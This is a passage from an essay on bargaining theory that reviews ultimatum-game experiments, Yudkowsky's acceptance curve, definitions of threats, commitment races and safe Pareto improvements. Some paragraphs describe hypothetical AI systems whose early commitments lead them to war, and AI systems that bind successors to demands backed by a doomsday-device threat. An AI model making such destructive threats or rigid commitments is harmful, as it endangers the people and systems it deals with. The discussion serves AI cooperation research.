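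That reading may be too generous. In the working-paper version, Falk and colleagues report that their data fit models that include both the proposer's intentions and who ends up with what, but not models based on only one of these. Resentment of a person who chose to be unfair would also explain why people forgive a proposer who had no choice. The experiment is better evidence against a pure dislike of unequal outcomes than against spite. The same is true of the finding, mentioned in *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game*, that people refuse significantly less often when they believe they are playing a computer, which they can neither deter nor hurt.

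*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) compared the ultimatum game with an "impunity game", in which a responder who refuses loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. Proposers chose between an even split and an 80:20 split without knowing which game they were in. The experimenters rematched players at random for 48 anonymous games and told proposers only their total score at the end, so no responder could teach a proposer a lesson or build a reputation. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers when refusing took away the proposer's share, but only 6.5% when the proposer kept it, even though they reported being angrier in the impunity game.

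Anger alone can't explain that difference. Most of these refusals seem to have depended on their effect on the proposer's payoff, as spite or a wish for equal shares would predict. But the acceptance curve predicts the same pattern, because the purpose of refusing under it is to reduce the proposer's payoff. Proposers couldn't learn from experience in this design, but they could still guess how people generally respond to an 80:20 split, and a responder's policy can affect offers through that guess.

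Other experiments found more refusals that served no such purpose. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) describes a study in which people refused unfair offers even when refusing increased inequality and they could not communicate with the proposer. Buskens and colleagues object that studies of this kind often used preset offers, which may have led responders to doubt that their decisions affected anyone. If the refusals were sincere, some people turn down money for reasons that neither the acceptance curve nor a desire to hurt the proposer can explain.

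Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, tested whether people who refuse unfair offers are defending fairness for everybody. They had the same people play a trust game, a prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player simply divides the money. They found no correlation between refusing unfair offers and generosity or cooperation in the other games. Answers to questions afterwards suggested that people refuse because they don't want an inferior status imposed on them. Yudkowsky's responder isn't generous either, so the missing correlation doesn't count against the curve. But someone protecting their status might refuse even when nothing could have deterred the offer. The evidence on generosity is also mixed, since Buskens and colleagues found that people who cared more about others refused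 more often when an offer fell short of what they expected.

### Human acceptance rates and the curve

Yudkowsky compares the curve with acceptance rates from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). In the paper's second study, 306 students each responded to 20 offers, four at each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $5 out of $10. The students also took a 17-question test of whether they could resist intuitive but wrong answers. The 96 "high scorers" got at least five questions right. Calvillo and Burgeno show this group's acceptance rates only in a graph, so the figures for it below are Yudkowsky's readings of the graph.

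| Offer | All students accept | Proposer expects | High scorers accept | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

The high scorers were exploitable, because proposers earned 57 cents more on average by offering them $4 than by offering $5. To remove that incentive, the high scorers would have had to accept $4 less than 82.5% of the time. Across the whole sample, offering $5 earned six cents more than offering $4, but the standard error of the $4 figure alone is about 12 cents, so either offer could be the better one.

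The students rejected offers below $4 much more often than the curve prescribes, which sets the acceptance rate for $3 at about 71%. Yudkowsky calls the human pattern "more vengeful" and suggests that people may be giving the proposer roughly what the proposer tried to give them. That fits the figures for $3 and $2 quite well. Yudkowsky also suggests that harshness might make sense if it offsets the lenient "doves" whom proposers hope to meet. But these averages already include any doves in the sample. An average acceptance rate just under 69% would have been low enough to make offering $3 less profitable than offering $5, and the actual rate was 45%. The explanation could still work if the students had brought their habits from a more lenient population.

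Few of the students seem to have been randomising in the way Yudkowsky recommends. Their individual acceptance rates over four $3 offers had a standard deviation of 0.42. This would have been about 0.25 if each student had accepted with a probability of 45%, and about 0.50 if each had either always accepted or always refused, so most of the variation was between people. A proposer who meets a stranger faces the same odds whether people have different thresholds or each person randomises. But the average acceptance rates give no reason to think that individuals were following a curve.

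The rates also depend on the set-up. In Calvillo and Burgeno's first study, 184 students from the same pool received a single offer of $2, and 54.3% of them accepted, twice the rate in the second study. A proposer offering $2 would have earned an average of $4.34 from the first group and $2.16 from the second. Calvillo and Burgeno paid only a random subset of participants in both studies, and they note that people refuse hypothetical offers more often than real ones.

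Students who did better on the reflection test accepted more offers, although the test explained only about 2% of the variation. In *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues (2011) found a somewhat stronger correlation of 0.27. Their participants accepted 7:3 splits only 45% of the time, 8:2 splits 17% of the time and 9:1 splits 11% of the time. If people refused because they had thought carefully about policies, we would expect more reflective people to refuse at least as often as everyone else. Yudkowsky's suggestion that people refuse by an evolved instinct avoids this problem. But Schwarz can offer a similar explanation, that evolution gave people a taste for revenge, and acceptance rates won't distinguish the two.

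The experiments are more useful to a proposer than to a responder. They show that offering a stranger $1 is usually a bad idea, even if it is the textbook solution. But they can't establish that the stranger is right to refuse, because a causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the table and conclude that people often make mistakes.

### Whether the acceptance curve is a threat

In standard game theory, a threat is a declared response that would harm both the other player and the one who carries it out. Suppose the responder announces that they will accept a 6:4 split with a probability of 83.2%, slightly below 5/6. If the proposer still offers that split, the proposer's expected payoff is $4.99 instead of $6, and the responder's is $3.33 instead of $4. Both are worse off than if the responder simply accepted, so the announcement is a threat. A threat deters when the harm exceeds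 what the other player would gain by ignoring it. This one should therefore work if the proposer believes it, since the harm is $1.01 and the gain from taking $6 instead of $5 is $1.

Supporters of LDT usually advise ignoring threats, because giving in to them encourages people to make more. If every conditional refusal is a threat, a proposer who follows this advice will offer $1, and a responder who makes no threats will accept it, which is the textbook solution. So either some threats are worth making and giving in to, or the advice must apply to only some conditional refusals.

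Arbital's article describes an LDT agent making a threat. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, "Nuke", which costs both players $100. The LDT agent moves second, against a CDT agent who can predict what it will do. It adopts the policy of defecting if the CDT agent cooperates and pressing Nuke otherwise, so the CDT agent cooperates. Nobody has derived that LDT agents would themselves resist such threats, so ignoring threats is still only a goal for the theory, and the acceptance curve doesn't contradict any established result.

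A narrower definition might count a demand as a threat only if it is for more than a fair share. Refusing offers below $5 would then be acceptable, but refusing offers below $9 would be a threat. This is close to ordinary usage. Few people would say that a homeowner threatens burglars by promising to call the police, but a stranger who promises to hit someone unless they hand over money is making a threat. The definition is least helpful when the players disagree about what is fair. A proposer who believes a 6:4 split is fair will see the acceptance curve as a threat meant to extract another dollar.

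Under another definition, an act is a threat if it makes sense only if it changes the other person's behaviour. Suppose a company tells a supplier that it will stop buying unless the price falls by 5%. If a competitor already charges 5% less, the company would switch anyway, so it is giving the supplier a useful warning. If the company has no better offer and hopes it won't have to leave, it is making a threat. The LDT responder gains from refusing $4 only through the effect on offers, so their refusal is also a threat by this standard, though for the same reason it isn't spite. A spiteful responder isn't making a threat, because they would refuse whether or not it affected offers.

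The responder might say that they settled their policy long ago and are only informing the proposer of it, but a responder who demands $9 could say the same.

A third approach compares the outcome of a refusal with a baseline. If the baseline is what the players would have had without meeting, a refusal is not a threat, because it leaves the proposer with the same $0. A blackmailer who publishes a secret leaves the victim worse off than if they had never met. This comparison separates refusal from blackmail without any notion of fairness. But it also means that a responder who demands $9 isn't making a threat, since refusing a lower offer leaves the proposer with $0 too.

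Raising the baseline to what rational players would get if they coordinated seems to solve this only with a further judgement about fairness. Such players would average $5 each across both roles, but any agreed split gives that average. Setting the baseline at $5 in every game requires judging that the two roles deserve equal treatment. Demanding $5 is then not a threat, and demanding $9 is. The line is also very sharp, since a demand for $5.01 would be a threat. With the curve, small errors about the line lose little money, but the responder still has to decide where the line is.

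Each of these definitions either relies on fairness or fails to separate a demand for $5 from a demand for $9. Players may not need a definition that avoids both problems. A proposer who thinks $5 is fair loses nothing by their own standard when they meet a demand for it, and can give in to a demand for $9 so rarely that the responder does no better on average than by demanding $5. Arbital's article describes the right response to extortion similarly, as accepting mutual destruction often enough that the extorter can't expect more than their fair gains. A player who follows this approach has to decide how much each side should fairly get, but not which demands are threats.

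## Dealing with a proposer who commits first or cannot predict the refusal

Refusing a low offer can benefit the responder only if the prospect of a refusal changes what proposers offer. Proposers don't have to predict the responder perfectly, and how confident they need to be depends on how the responder refuses.

Doubt about a single responder has the same effect as lenient "doves" in a population of responders. Suppose the proposer thinks the responder will either follow a known policy or accept anything. If the policy is to refuse every offer below $5, offering $4 is a mistake if the proposer gives the policy a probability above 1/6. If the policy is Yudkowsky's acceptance curve, the proposer must be more than 99% sure of it for the same offer to be a mistake. A responder who is hard to predict should therefore refuse more often than the curve prescribes, although even certain refusal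 won't deter an offer of $4 if the proposer gives the policy a probability below 1/6.

### Publishing the odds

A responder can make their policy predictable by announcing it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-person account of doing this before an annual performance review. The writer, who runs a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, told their boss they would certainly stay if they got the highest rating, with 90% probability after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% if put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the writer rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

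The reasoning behind the acceptance curve shows when these percentages would work, though the author did not derive them this way. Suppose a lower rating saves the company money on the author's raise. A 90% chance of staying removes the incentive to give an average rating only if the saving is less than a ninth of what the company gains by keeping the author on the top rating. The limit rises to three-sevenths of that gain for the 70% figure and to the whole gain for the 50% figure. The policy would also have penalised an average rating that the author deserved, whereas a responder using the acceptance curve always accepts a fair offer.

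A commenter objected that the usual ultimatum game is played once, between people who can't communicate and know little about each other. The responder then can't publish anything, and proposers can rely only on a general idea of how people behave. Another commenter thought the announcement had worked because the company was used to quantitative risk. Elsewhere, an employee who made such an announcement might lose their colleagues' trust and get a reputation for playing tricky games.

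A responder who randomises also has to convince others that the randomising is real. An employee who would rather stay has a reason to skip the roll, and a boss who suspects this will ignore the announced odds. The author's boss did not see the die, because the author would have wanted to keep a low roll private while looking for another job. The author had offered to publish a hash of the seed for a random number generator, which would have fixed the seed without revealing it, but the employer thought this unnecessary. The hash alone would not have proved much, since the author could have chosen a seed that gave the result they wanted. To prevent this, the boss would have had to supply part of the seed after the hash was published.

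Past behaviour is weak evidence too. A responder who follows the acceptance curve will accept ten offers of $4 in a row about 16% of the time, so ten acceptances do not show that the responder is bluffing. If the responder claims to refuse everything below $5, accepting one such offer is enough to show a bluff.

### A proposer who has already committed

The commenter who raised the objection about communication also imagined a proposer who hears the odds and replies that they locked in an offer of 20% before they knew whom they would be playing. Announcing a policy can no longer change that offer.

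Samin's 2024 post recommends using the same curve whatever led to the offer. The responder accepts $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6 whether the proposer chose it freely, made an honest mistake or promised never to offer more. If the responder made an exception for commitments, proposers would have a reason to commit to $4. Yudkowsky says the same about a responder who commits to demanding more than a fair share, however early they do so.

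Samin extends this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and both get −100. Samin considers it fair to decide who swerves by tossing a coin, which gives each driver an average of 2.

Suppose one driver commits to going straight. If the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*). This is less than 2 when *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%, so Samin recommends swerving 97% of the time.

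| Response to the committed driver | Committed driver expects | Other driver expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 5 | −1 |
| Swerve 97% of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 |
| Never swerve | −100 | −100 |
| *Fair coin toss, without a commitment* | *2* | *2* |

Samin points out that this is much better than never giving in. But someone facing a driver who is certain to go straight would do even better by always swerving. The extra loss of 2.97 is worthwhile only if the policy discourages enough drivers from committing.

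The policy also requires knowing how bad a crash would be for the other driver. If their payoff from a crash is only −10, the safe probability of swerving falls to just under 80%, and the driver who uses it expects about −20.8, because deterring an opponent with little to lose takes a higher risk of crashing. Drivers also have a reason to exaggerate how bad a crash would be for them. A driver whose crash payoff is −100, but who persuades the other that it is −1,000, raises the apparently safe probability to about 99.7% and expects about 4.7 from going straight. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other player's payoffs not to give in at all, which in Chicken means a certain crash if the other driver really will go straight.

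### Rocks, boulders and imitations

A critic of LDT on LessWrong imagines a rock with "$9" painted on it. An LDT player facing the rock takes the remaining $1. The critic argues that the rock must be more rational by the usual standard of LDT's supporters, because it gets more money. A responder who follows the acceptance curve avoids this problem, since the rock then gets slightly less than $5 on average. Samin would treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other player, even if the stone's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the response, because people will then throw fewer stones.

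That can't be the right way to treat every stone. A commenter on Samin's post notes that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, or an animal that can't reason about drivers. But if drivers give way to anything that can't reason about them, other players have an incentive to look like boulders. They could also send someone else in their place, as in another commenter's example of a company that leaves complaints to customer service staff whose main job is to send people away with nothing.

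Samin replies that the cause of the behaviour matters. An agent using UDT or FDT swerves for a boulder that nobody put there to influence drivers, but resists a player who turned into a boulder because they expected people to swerve. By the same reasoning, the customer's real opponent is the company, not its staff. This qualifies Samin's advice to ignore what produced an offer, because the responder now has to consider whether anyone produced it hoping the responder would give in.

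The responder often can't tell by looking whether a rock is real, but can choose a policy for all rocks by estimating how common each kind would be. Suppose some $1 offers come from real rocks, and others would come from proposers who imitate rocks when that earns them more and otherwise offer $5. If these proposers can predict the responder perfectly, following the acceptance curve costs the responder 45 cents for each real rock and earns an extra $4 for each would-be imitator. The curve is better than always accepting if would-be imitators make up more than about 10% of the two groups combined. In Samin's version of Chicken, they would have to make up about half. Drivers should swerve around boulders on a mountain road, because hardly any of them are there because someone expected drivers to swerve.

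If the policy works, the imitators give up, and almost every rock the responder meets is real. The responder must still refuse some of the real rocks' offers, because otherwise the imitators would return. Schwarz's objection to FDT, that people already facing a blackmailer do better by paying, seems especially strong here.

### Commitment races and the symmetry objection

If the player who commits first gets more, both will want to be first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this can end badly. Being first depends on what each player had learned about the other's commitments before making their own, not on clock time. If two drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels without seeing each other do it, they crash. The pressure to be early also makes people commit before they have thought things through.

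In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide early to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard, which gives both players the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. When they meet years later, they end up at war, although each adopted its policy only to avoid being bullied.

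Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to a player who seems committed. If both agents used something like the acceptance curve, and their ideas of fairness were close, they would avoid most of the damage. Kokotajlo replied that the argument about commitment races concerned agents who look only at the consequences of their actions from now on, and that Yudkowsky's agent isn't one of them. So they disagree partly about which kinds of agents there will be.

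Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk objects more generally, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), that the acceptance curve does not remove the deadlock between two LDT players who would each like to commit first. To avoid being exploited, a responder who follows the curve won't let their policy depend on the proposer's, and hopes the proposer will adapt to it. But the proposer can do the same. If two updateless players ignore each other's demands, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken.

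DiGiovanni doubts the reply that sufficiently capable players would all reason their way to the fair policy. Two players can accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model a problem or which evidence they notice, so one player's choice need not determine the other's. It is also hard to say which bargaining method is most effective without knowing whom the player will meet. But DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since more kinds of players will accept a fair demand, which makes it less risky. That is a good practical reason for making fair demands, but it depends on a prediction about the other players that UDT by itself doesn't supply.

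Promising to back down when demands conflict doesn't obviously help either. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead have promised to give way if the demands were incompatible. But a player who expects the other to give way has a reason to demand more, so both may prefer an unconditional demand.

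*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a player can resist the other player's influence by not simulating that player until after committing. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends the narrower claim that the solution prevents a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster. The acceptance curve offers similar protection because small disagreements reduce expected payoffs only slightly, but it does not determine who should yield.

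### What an updateless player should already believe

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that an updateless player's choice depends heavily on their prior, the beliefs they start from. Learning about an opponent helps a player respond well, but it can also let the opponent influence the response. Even thinking about what the opponent might do can have this effect. A player who thinks a commitment will probably work may want to make it before learning more.

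Two updateless proposers can each commit to offering $1, and both assume that responders either give in or refuse outright. The first starts out believing that 80% of responders will give in, so it expects $7.20 from committing and prefers that to the $5 from a fair offer. The second starts out believing that only 40% will give in, so it expects $3.60 from committing and makes the fair offer. Both apply the same theory correctly, but the first will get nothing from a responder who refuses everything below $5.

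Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. He did not recognise the description of updatelessness as a refusal to learn or a fear of information. Information shouldn't harm such an agent unless someone accepts a loss to punish it for knowing something.

Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and can decide in advance to let an action depend on what they learn. But they have to make that decision from their prior, and agents with different priors may make incompatible choices. Greater intelligence might not solve this, because the opponent becomes more intelligent too. Soto compared this to Go, where improving makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself.

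Yudkowsky's reply addresses the idea of an agent that is afraid to learn, but it doesn't show that two updateless agents will choose compatible policies. They would need sufficiently similar expectations about each other, or a shared idea of fairness, to do that.

### The blackmailer who defeats the formula

Under the policy formula, an LDT agent gives in to an opponent who punishes every other policy. In Arbital's prisoner's dilemma with a "Nuke" button, such an opponent defects if the agent's policy is to cooperate unconditionally, and otherwise presses Nuke. With the payoffs the article uses for another version of the dilemma, the agent gets 0 by cooperating unconditionally and −100 with any other policy.

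The formula treats a committed proposer in the same way. If the offer will be $1 under every policy, policies that accept it earn a dollar and those that refuse it earn nothing. Accepting is therefore the best policy under the formula, which does not support Samin's advice to use the same curve whatever led to the offer. It could support that advice if the responder's model included the proposer's decision whether to commit, and if that decision depended on the responder's policy. When the problem stipulates what the proposer will do, the formula gives the responder no reason to ask whether anyone would have made that commitment against a responder who refuses.

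Arbital calls the missing result a "no-blackmail equilibrium", in which agents make mutually beneficial trades but don't reward destructive threats. Wei Dai, who had been thinking about commitment races since 2009, said he did not know how to generalise Yudkowsky's reasoning about the ultimatum game into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing properties a solution should have and had no way to derive one from first principles.

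### Agreeing on a fallback

More recently, researchers have tried to reduce the harm from failed bargains without deciding who should get the better deal. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off as before, whatever those strategies were. Players can accept such a change without agreeing on what is fair.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, studies players who submit programs that can respond to each other. A "renegotiation program" starts with a default strategy. If both players use such programs and name the same improvement on the outcome their defaults would produce, they get that improvement. Otherwise they play their defaults. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, one side demands half of the influence over a future AI system's values,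 while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Renegotiation lets both sides keep their demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, they will fight without the device.

The 2024 paper proposes a fallback that leaves neither player worse off than if they had conceded completely. Suppose a proposer insists on keeping $8 and a responder insists on $5. A proposer who concedes would get $5, and a responder who concedes would get $2. A fallback could give them those amounts and discard the other $3. Under the acceptance curve, an offer of $2 earns the responder $1.24 on average and the proposer $4.98, so both would prefer the fallback. The ultimatum game doesn't let players discard money, but a lottery would give the same average result with an 8:2 split half the time, an even split 20% of the time and nothing otherwise.

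This is the same outcome as in Armstrong's 2013 proposal, and it has the same weakness: the proposer loses nothing by insisting on $9 instead of $8. A small penalty for larger demands would help here too.

Players may also refuse to take part, a problem DiGiovanni raised in 2023 for the series of increasingly unfair outcomes that Yudkowsky had proposed in 2013. A player who expects their opponent to back down may reject the whole procedure, because making conflict less damaging could encourage the opponent to demand more. The 2026 agenda therefore discusses requiring players to make the same demands they would have made if their opponent had not agreed to a fallback. Players who reject fallbacks might also bargain harder against those who accept them, and players might insist on different fallbacks.

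The 2024 paper gives conditions under which players would individually choose to take part. Each must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to a different program, and the existing results assume that neither player commits before the other. A proposer who has already committed violates that assumption. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may not need the assumption, but says the work still needs checking. A later post, from 2026, listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, argues that researchers should stop assuming the players are in equilibrium and instead consider what they could reasonably believe about each other.

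A fallback would reduce what the responder loses by refusing a proposer who has fixed a demand but can still agree on what happens if the demand is refused. It would not determine how much the responder should demand, and it would not help against a proposer that cannot agree to anything, such as a rock.
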